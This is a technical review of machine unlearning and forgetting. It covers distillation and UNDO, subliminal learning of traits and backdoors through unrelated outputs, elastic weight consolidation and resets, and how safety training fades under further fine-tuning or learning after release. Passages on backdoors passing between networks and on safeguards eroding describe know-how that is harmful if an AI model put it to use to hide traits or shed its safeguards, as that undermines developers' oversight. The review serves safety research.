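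Distillation also removed unwanted material less effectively when that material resembled what the model was meant to keep. In a test with children's stories, researchers suppressed a small model's ability to write about trees and distilled it, but the student was still easy to retrain to write about them. In another preliminary experiment, they left the unwanted material out of the distillation texts without suppressing it in the teacher. The student did well on that material anyway, probably because the teacher's predictions on similar texts contained enough information about it. Leaving out the unwanted material did work for Korean, which has little in common with English.

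One objection to distilling a suppressed model is that it is just data filtering. The suppressed model gives useless predictions on texts it classifies as unwanted, and a developer could train a separate classifier to filter out those texts instead. The reply is that suppression needs far fewer labels. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. A developer can also test the suppressed model before distillation, but sees the effect of a filter only after training. However, a classifier can also learn from a small labelled sample, so the practical difference may be modest.

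### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Distilling into a random network takes about as much training as the original model did. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer suppresses the unwanted ability, damages a copy of the suppressed model, and then repairs the copy by distilling the undamaged suppressed model into it. The damage follows the formula

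damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × N,

where N is a set of random weights of the kind used to start training. The developer chooses α, which sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β, which sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student is a completely new network.

In their main experiments β was 0.1 and α ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. They repaired each copy until it reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or until it had gone through the training data once. They scored robustness on a scale where 0 means no better than suppression alone and 1 means as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data.

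More damage made the model more robust but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with repair time, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. About 30% of the computation of retraining gave about half of the robustness. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation. Lee and colleagues counted only training steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher at each step. Including it adds roughly a third when the teacher and student are the same size.

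UNDO also withstood 500 steps of retraining better than RepNoise and the other methods tested. But it worked much less well when the researchers tried to remove knowledge of the biology and computer-security questions in WMDP from Gemma-2-2B, a model that Google had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. With α = 0.25, UNDO made relearning slower, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55% to 49%. The score fell to 37% at α = 0.35 and to 25%, the level expected from guessing, at α = 0.6. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability.

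Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number Gemma was originally trained on. With α = 0.6, their small models had needed 20 to 35% of the original training data, which for Gemma would be at least 400 billion tokens. An AI company could afford that, but nobody has yet shown that the small-model results would hold for larger models.

The formula also gives reason for caution, because the damage breaks the model's behaviour without hiding much of what its weights held. For Gemma, β was zero, so the damage only shrank every weight by a quarter, and anyone could recover the suppressed model by dividing the weights by 0.75. Even with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the copy keeps 40% of each old weight and gets noise only 6% as large as fresh random weights. Any real forgetting therefore has to happen during the repair, as new learning overwrites the old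 weights.

Unlike noisy fine-tuning, UNDO has no proof of forgetting. Its results come from relearning tests of broad skills, which don't show whether a specific piece of information, such as a password, would survive.

### Is cheap removal possible at all?

Some researchers conclude from these experiments that robust removal will always take a large fraction of the compute that retraining takes. Because the same weights support many behaviours, properly removing an ability such as multiplication means rebuilding whatever supported it, which takes more compute the more there is to rebuild. On this view, robust removal requires enough damage to the network, though that damage doesn't guarantee it, and it may be a mistake to look for a robust algorithm that needs little compute.

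This is a conjecture based on how existing methods fail, and its supporters acknowledge that they have no formal argument. Dolgova and Stich's argument suggests the same conclusion, but it covers procedures that forget everything, whereas a developer usually wants to remove one thing. One critic guessed that more carefully targeted noise could remove it almost perfectly using 1% of the original training computation. Neither side has shown that its estimate is right.

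The conjecture is most convincing for skills that use the same mechanisms as the model's other abilities. Ghosal and colleagues found that random strings were easier to remove than stories, so removing a memorised key may take much less rebuilding than removing multiplication. The cost of distillation also matters less to a company that already plans to distil its model, since it would only need to add the suppression step beforehand.

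### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

The teacher's outputs on unwanted material can leak information about it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, who also worked on the distillation paper, and other researchers reported that information can also pass through outputs on apparently unrelated material. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment. They instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a second copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction, and then ask it to name its favourite animal. In one test, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

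A simpler version uses a small image classifier. The teacher has one output for each of the ten handwritten digits, plus three extra outputs that its training ignores. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the three extra outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student classifies over half of the digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance, although it has never trained on a label.

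A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Let u + v be the strength of a trait and u an unrelated output. The teacher starts with u = 3 and v = 5, so its trait has a strength of 8. Training raises both weights by 2, to 5 and 7, which brings the trait to 12. A student that starts with the same weights, 3 and 5, then learns to copy only the teacher's unrelated output, which is now 5. The student's u rises to 5 and its v stays at 5, so its trait rises from 8 to 10, half the teacher's increase, even though its training never included the trait.

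If a student instead starts with u = 9 and v = 1, copying the same output lowers its u to 5, so its trait falls from 10 to 6. The teacher's output is informative only to a student whose starting values carry information about the teacher's starting values.

The general argument is short. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that lists how fast each copied output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the outputs differ by about JΔ. The student's first step, with learning rate η and a squared-error loss, is

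step = η JᵀJΔ, so step · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step can therefore never point away from the teacher's weights, whatever the outputs are about.

Moving towards the teacher doesn't always mean acquiring its abilities, however. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, filled this gap for the digit classifier. They considered a teacher that takes one training step on a picture and a student that takes one step to match the extra outputs. The change in the student's digit scores is approximately

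η × η_T × M Mᵀ × (the change in scores that would reduce the teacher's error),

where η_T is the teacher's learning rate and M describes how the digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same weights. A matrix of the form M Mᵀ can shrink a direction or tilt it, but can't reverse it, so the student's scores never move against the correct answer. The number of extra outputs limits how many independent directions can get through. With different starting weights, the two halves of the product no longer match and the guarantee disappears.

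Real training takes many steps, and each one has a tiny effect. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured the angle between the direction in which the student moved and the direction that would have improved its digit classification. The two directions were less than 90 degrees apart on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, which is almost a right angle. The student's accuracy still averaged 55%, ranging from 26% to 76% between runs.

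### When the starting weights differ

If subliminal learning always required shared starting weights, a developer could prevent it by starting the student from new random ones. The original experiments found no transfer between separately initialised models, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared versions of Pythia that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

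| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row is far above chance. The effect is usually small, but one student in that group rose by 61 points. The effect also appeared between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs. The largest rises between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language.

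Those students learned from lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues also tried a set-up closer to Lee and colleagues', in which the student learned to match the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text that didn't mention the animal. In that set-up, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students built on the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage.

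Much of this is probably ordinary leakage. The teacher gives words like "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and the student copies that directly. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and it almost vanished between a small Pythia model and a larger one. A developer who distils a suppressed model should therefore worry about slightly raised probabilities on harmless text as well as on the forget set.

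In the experiments with full probabilities, copies of Pythia saved after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps could pass on a preference as teachers but picked up almost none as students. The ability to pick one up appeared by step 4,000. This is only partly reassuring, because although a student with random weights can't pick up much at first, a full distillation turns it into a capable model while it is still learning from the same teacher.

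Most of this work concerns preferences, which are cruder than the information that people want to remove. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and backdoors can also pass from the old network to the new one. One such ability was applying an arbitrary rule, computed by a random network, that turns four integers into four others. The new network did this better than a model given up to 128 worked examples in its prompt. The rule is closer to a random code than a preference for owls is, but the result doesn't show that a code could also pass between networks.

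### Is a damaged copy safe?

The student in UNDO is a damaged copy of its own teacher, so it may meet the conditions for subliminal learning much better than a fresh network does. The general argument above needs only a small difference between the two sets of weights. In UNDO that difference is

Δ = α × (suppressed weights − βN).

When α is small, the repair should begin by moving the weights back towards the teacher's, which still hold the suppressed ability. The teacher's weights are also close by and solve the repair task perfectly. When α is large, the approximation is no longer accurate, so this argument can't be used to predict where the repair will lead.

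Lee and colleagues found that lightly damaged copies were the easiest to retrain, as this account predicts. But these copies also start with more of the old weights, which would explain the result without subliminal learning.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, came closest to testing the effect of noise. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as both teacher and student. The student's preference for the teacher's animal then rose 1.9 times as much as without noise in one model and 1.3 times as much in another. They conclude that the transfer depends largely on meaningless quirks in the weights, which the noise multiplied. In UNDO, only the student gets the noise, so the two models no longer share those quirks exactly. That should weaken the transfer, but UNDO's noise is small and the shrinkage leaves the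 pattern of the old weights intact.

How the student trains also matters. Nief and colleagues found transfer when they trained a small set of added weights, but not when they trained the whole network, which is what UNDO does. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so training the whole network isn't a dependable safeguard.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a suppressed ability passes from a teacher to a partly corrupted copy of itself. A researcher could damage two copies of a model equally, then train one to match the suppressed model's outputs and the other to match those of a model that never had the ability. If the first copy then relearned the ability faster than the second, the suppressed model's outputs must have carried some trace of it. Until someone runs that test, a developer who wants to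 remove information has good reason to prefer a student with new random weights, even though training it takes more computation.

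## When should a learner forget, and when should it retain?

A learner should keep whatever still helps with its tasks and forget only what someone has a reason to remove. This is difficult in neural networks because the usual ways of protecting knowledge also protect secrets, while overwriting knowledge can also erase safety training. Researchers call the general problem the stability-plasticity trade-off. A change that improves a network's ability to keep what it learned earlier (stability) often harms its ability to learn something new (plasticity), and vice versa.

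### How networks hold on to old knowledge

The simplest protection against forgetting is replay. The developer mixes stored examples from earlier training with the new data, so the network trains on both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that networks don't suffer from catastrophic forgetting when data from every task are mixed. But the stored data must grow with the number of tasks, which they considered impractical for long sequences of tasks.

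Replay also makes later removal harder. If the replay store holds a copy of a record that somebody wants deleted, and the developer removes the record only from the weights, the next round of replay will teach it to the model again. Jagielski and colleagues found that repetition also makes the memory more durable. Replaying only retained examples avoids both problems, and unlearning methods such as gradient difference do this to protect the rest of the model.

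Kirkpatrick and colleagues' own method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), doesn't need to store old examples. When a network moves from task A to task B, it minimises

loss on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − aᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the current value of a weight, aᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on task A depend on that weight. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most to A.

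In the two-weight model from an earlier section, the old training set the weights to 3 and 7. A new example requires them to add up to 12, and ordinary training raises both by 1. If the first weight matters nine times as much to the old task as the second, EWC with a small λ instead moves the weights to near 3.2 and 8.8, because it penalizes changes to the first weight nine times as heavily.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, with each new task shuffling the pixels of every picture in a different fixed way. Ordinary training forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that resisted changes to every weight equally preserved them better but left the network too little freedom to learn new ones. EWC preserved the earlier tasks and learned the new ones, with only a modest rise in errors as the tasks accumulated. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained networks on ten Atari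 games in turn, scored so that reaching human level in all ten would give a total of 10. Ordinary training never scored above 1, while networks with EWC learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication under the same title, confirmed on handwritten digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

The springs make old data harder to remove because they pull the weights towards values those data produced. In the earlier example, two models' single weights differed by 10 because only one model had trained on a secret. Shrinking both weights by 1% a step and adding noise made the models almost indistinguishable. EWC instead pulls each weight towards its own old value. If the pull is also 1% a step and the new data don't affect the weight, the gap stays at 10 for ever. The noise still levels off at a standard deviation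 of 0.71, so the KL divergence settles at about 100 nats and an observer could almost always tell which model had trained on the secret.

EWC also needs a stored copy of the old weights, which preserves any secrets encoded in them. Even the Fisher values can reveal training data. In Guo and colleagues' linear model, where example *i* has a nonzero value only for input *i*, Fᵢ is above zero only if example *i* was in the data.

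A developer who expects to remove something, such as a secret, could calculate the Fisher values on the retained data alone. There would then be little or no penalty for changing a weight that only the secret uses, and noise could erase that weight without harming anything else. But the penalty would still protect a secret stored in weights that the retained data also use. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a good deal of such sharing, even between two tasks that shuffled almost all of an image's pixels differently. The network used largely separate weights for these tasks in its early layers but many of the same ones near its output.

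### When forgetting helps learning

Retaining everything can also make a network learn worse. In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) proposed that several existing training methods succeed because they repeatedly damage what a network has learned and then retrain it. They argued that features useful under many conditions get stronger with each round, while features that fit only a few examples tend to disappear. They trained a small digit classifier on data in which a tenth of the pictures had random labels. Even after the classifier fit every label, reinitialising some of its weights reduced its accuracy more on the mislabelled pictures than on the others.

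One method keeps the early layers of a network, resets the later layers to new random weights, and trains the whole network again. On a collection of flower photographs with few pictures of each type, a network with ordinary training classified 51.0% of the images correctly. Ten further rounds of training raised this to 66.9% without resets and 70.9% with them. Resets also helped on four other small collections, but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

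Each reset in the flower experiment replaced about 75% of the weights, but the gain depended on the quarter that remained. When the researchers froze the early layers after the first round, further resets brought no significant improvement. By Zhou and colleagues' definition, a forgetting operation must preserve some information about the training data. A network has to retain enough to build on earlier rounds but forget enough that it doesn't tend to return to the same solution. Retraining uses the same data as before, so it can restore whatever the reset removed.

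In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa on English for 125,000 updates. Every 1,000 updates, they reset the embedding layer, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token, to random values. To adapt the model to another language, they froze the rest of the network and trained the embedding layer on 5 million tokens of that language, far less than such adaptation normally uses. Separately, they trained the rest of the network on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then combined the two parts.

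On this task the model averaged 62.7% across the new languages, compared with 53.3% for a model without resets. Accuracy rose most in Thai, from 35.3% to 59.7%, but fell by 3 points in Vietnamese and 1 point in English. Resets also made adaptation faster. After 5,000 updates in the new language, the model with resets averaged 57.8% and the one without averaged 37.2%, where guessing would give about 33%. Mikel Artetxe, one of the researchers, explains in Quanta Magazine's *How Selective Forgetting Can Help AI Learn Better* that with repeated resets "the entire model becomes used to resetting".

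This method also works because most of the network keeps what it has learned, so a secret stored outside the embedding layer could survive every reset. The other layers may even hold traces of the discarded embeddings, having trained alongside them. Ghosal and colleagues proved that such traces can remain in a simple network after a developer deletes some of its weights.

Resets can also preserve a network's ability to learn new tasks. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on long series of tasks gradually get worse at learning new ones, and that continually reinitialising a small number of little-used units prevented this. Because the method picks units that contribute little to the network, it may not fulfil a request to remove information that came from a particular source. A secret, for example, could be in a unit that the network uses all the time.

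### Can a learner adapt without forgetting?

In theory, a learner can take in new data without losing anything. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, define forgetting as an inconsistency in a learner's predictions. They have the learner generate data from its own predictions and then update on those data. Since the data contain nothing that the learner didn't already have, its predictions should stay the same on average. If they change, the update has lost information. The learner's propensity to forget over k such updates is

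Γₖ = D(q ‖ qₖ*),

where q is its current predictions about the future, qₖ* is its average predictions after the k updates, and D is a measure of the difference between distributions, such as the KL divergence.

Suppose a learner has seen a coin land heads twice and tails once. It estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), a standard Bayesian rule, which gives 60%. Now it generates one more toss from this prediction. With probability 0.6 the toss is heads and the estimate rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it is tails and the estimate falls to 3/6. The average is

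0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

so the update has lost nothing. Another learner remembers only the last toss and gives that side a probability of 90%. If the last toss was heads, one generated toss changes its average prediction for heads from 90% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This learner forgets.

Sanati and colleagues prove that an exact Bayesian learner never forgets in this sense, even if its assumptions about the world are wrong. Its parameters still change with each observation, so a change in parameters doesn't by itself mean that information is gone. They leave open whether any other useful learning rule has the same property.

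A Bayesian learner that has to forget something therefore can't rely on new data to push it out. But it can reverse the original update. If D is the full data, R is the retain set and the examples are independent once the parameters w are known, then

P(w | R) ∝ P(w | D) / P(forget set | w).

A learner that estimates a coin's chance of heads by counting tosses can forget a toss by subtracting it from the count. If it has seen two heads and one tail, deleting one head changes the estimate to 50%, exactly as if that toss had never happened. Retention and removal don't conflict for this learner, because it stores its evidence as counts that can be subtracted. A neural network normally keeps only its final weights, which don't show what each example contributed.

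EWC starts from the same Bayesian rule, but approximates what the old data imply about the weights with a bell curve centred on the old weights. A developer could try to subtract one example's contribution from that curve. In a deep network this approximation is rough, so the subtraction would be inexact and might leave a trace of the example.

The theory covers only information that affects a learner's predictions. Sanati and colleagues explicitly exclude stored information that never does, so an unused secret in the weights doesn't count as remembered. Their measure can show that an update rule tends to lose information, but not that every trace of a particular item is gone.

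In their experiments, small networks forgot somewhat even when the data distribution stayed the same, and forgetting rose sharply when the task changed. When the researchers varied network size and an optimiser setting, training loss fell fastest at a moderate level of forgetting. This finding fits Zhou and colleagues' results, although it concerns training speed, not accuracy on new data.

### Why safety training is the hard case

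Safety training changes the same weights as any other training, so whatever erases unwanted content can also erase safeguards. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared how well safety training and other skills survive further training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on one task and then another, in both orders. Three of the tasks taught capabilities, such as answering school science questions. The other three taught safety: recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) and responding well after an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues).

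Accuracy fell more on the safety task than on the capability task in all nine pairs. The table shows the losses in percentage points, averaged over the three capability tasks.

| Safety task | Loss of safety when it came first | Loss of capability when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| BBQ | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 2.8 | −0.2 |

After training on any of the three capability tasks, the model's judgement of toxic statements worsened more for statements about Muslims than for statements about other groups.

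Ung and colleagues suggest that safety training ends in a narrower valley of the loss. If later training changes the weights by Δ, the loss on the first task rises by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δ‖²,

where H describes the curvature of that loss and ρ is its largest curvature in any direction. The same change in the weights does more harm in a steep, narrow valley than in a wide one. ToxiGen and BBQ had much sharper valleys than the capability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues had a wider one and lost little. Sharpness accounted for about 85% of the variation in forgetting, though with only six tasks. The Fisher values in EWC also approximate curvature, so EWC would put stiff springs on the weights involved.

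Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, found that during safety training, language models forgot unsafe examples much more than safe examples or ordinary tasks. They took models that already had some safety training and fine-tuned them on a mixture of all three. They then gave the models more safety training and measured forgetting by how much less closely the models' answers matched those in the mixture.

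Models forgot unsafe examples clearly faster than other material only when the models were larger and the later safety data concerned the same kind of problem. A model with 334 million weights forgot all the material at about the same rate. Unbiased examples made biased ones fade faster, but when the safety data covered a different problem, unsafe examples faded no faster than ordinary tasks.

These results are compatible because in both experiments the model learned the material that faded first, and later training pushed it away from that material. Zhao and colleagues saw safety training fade too. When they fine-tuned their 7-billion-weight model on the mixture, its score on a measure of bias rose from 0.00 to 0.57. The unsafe examples then faded fastest because the safety data taught the opposite answers to the same kind of question, whereas the ordinary tasks had little to do with the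 safety data.

Both groups used BBQ, which makes the reversal easier to see. Some of its questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. Zhao and colleagues' biased examples taught the model to pick a stereotype instead, and safety training taught it to stop. Ung and colleagues' science questions always had a definite answer, so they may have taught the model to stop choosing "can't answer". After training on those questions, the model got 54.6% of BBQ right. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, as in the training set, a model that got only those wrong would score 50%. Ung and colleagues report that the model generally did much worse on the unanswerable questions.

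Neither experiment achieved complete forgetting. When Zhao and colleagues alternated between biased data and safety training, the bias came back as soon as the model saw the biased data again, and it grew stronger over the rounds. In Ung and colleagues' experiments, revisiting as little as 5% of the safety data nearly restored the original performance. They didn't give the same 5% to a model without earlier safety training, so it's unclear how much of the recovery came from traces of that training in the weights.

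Further training can disable a safeguard that a model should retain without removing a secret that it should forget. This can happen when forgetting is shallow and leaves traces of both in the weights. A trace of the safeguard is no use if the safeguard no longer works in practice, but any trace of the secret is a failure, even if the model never outputs it.

Zhao and colleagues' method, ForgetFilter, uses forgetting only to find the unsafe examples. The developer saves a copy of the model, then trains the model on the mixed data and afterwards on safe data. A word-overlap score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the model reproduces each mixed example before and after the safe training. The developer discards any example whose score falls by more than a threshold, 0.1 by default, and then trains the saved copy on the remaining examples. The final model has never trained on the discarded examples,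 so its weights hold no trace of them unless the saved copy's already did.

This reduced the bias score from 0.57 to 0.08. Safety training after the mixed data lowered the score to 0.01, but accuracy on the ordinary task was 75.7%, compared with 83.1% for ForgetFilter. Replaying safe examples alongside the mixed data lowered the bias score only to 0.41. The filter still lets some harmful examples reach the final model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe examples it catches with the share of examples it flags that are unsafe, was 82 to 91% for biased examples but only 69 to 73% for harmful conversations.

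The order of these steps also matters for a developer who wants to remove a secret. A method that erases all earlier training will erase the safeguards too, so safety training has to come after it. The developer should check for leftover information before safety training, because a model trained to refuse questions may refuse one whether or not it still holds the answer. Ung and colleagues similarly chose a model without refusal training because refusals could have obscured how much it had forgotten.

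### Models that keep learning after release

The problem becomes harder if a model's weights keep changing while people use it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes forgetting as potentially harmful when a model loses its guardrails and potentially beneficial when it loses harmful behaviour. The agenda lists several open questions, including why forgetting happens, how developers can control which abilities a model loses, and what measurements would show that its safety properties have survived. It also lists how fast models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate, a question on which it reports no known earlier work.

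The formula about narrow valleys gives a partial answer. It sets an upper limit on the damage from a given change in the weights, and making the change ten times larger raises that limit 100 times. But the formula is reliable only for small changes and for behaviour that the safety data cover.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware. Some users then push back on refusals, often for legitimate reasons such as security testing, and the assistant learns that giving in tends to satisfy people. After six months it may refuse much less often, even though nobody attacked it, so the original test result would no longer describe its behavior. In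 January 2026 the initiative judged that the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale and probably would not for some time.

One of its suggestions is to require that a released model stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers examined. A distance weighted by curvature, as in EWC's penalty, would be more informative than the raw distance between the weights, because a small change in a steep direction can disable a safeguard while a large change in a flat direction does nothing.

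Another suggestion is to keep the weights that hold the model's safety behaviour separate from the weights that learn from users. This would also help with removing user data. If the safety weights stay frozen, deleting the user-trained weights restores exactly the model that testers examined, which never trained on anything users said. To remove only one user's data, the company would have to retrain the user-trained weights on everyone else's conversations. It would therefore have to store those conversations, creating another copy of data that users might later want deleted.
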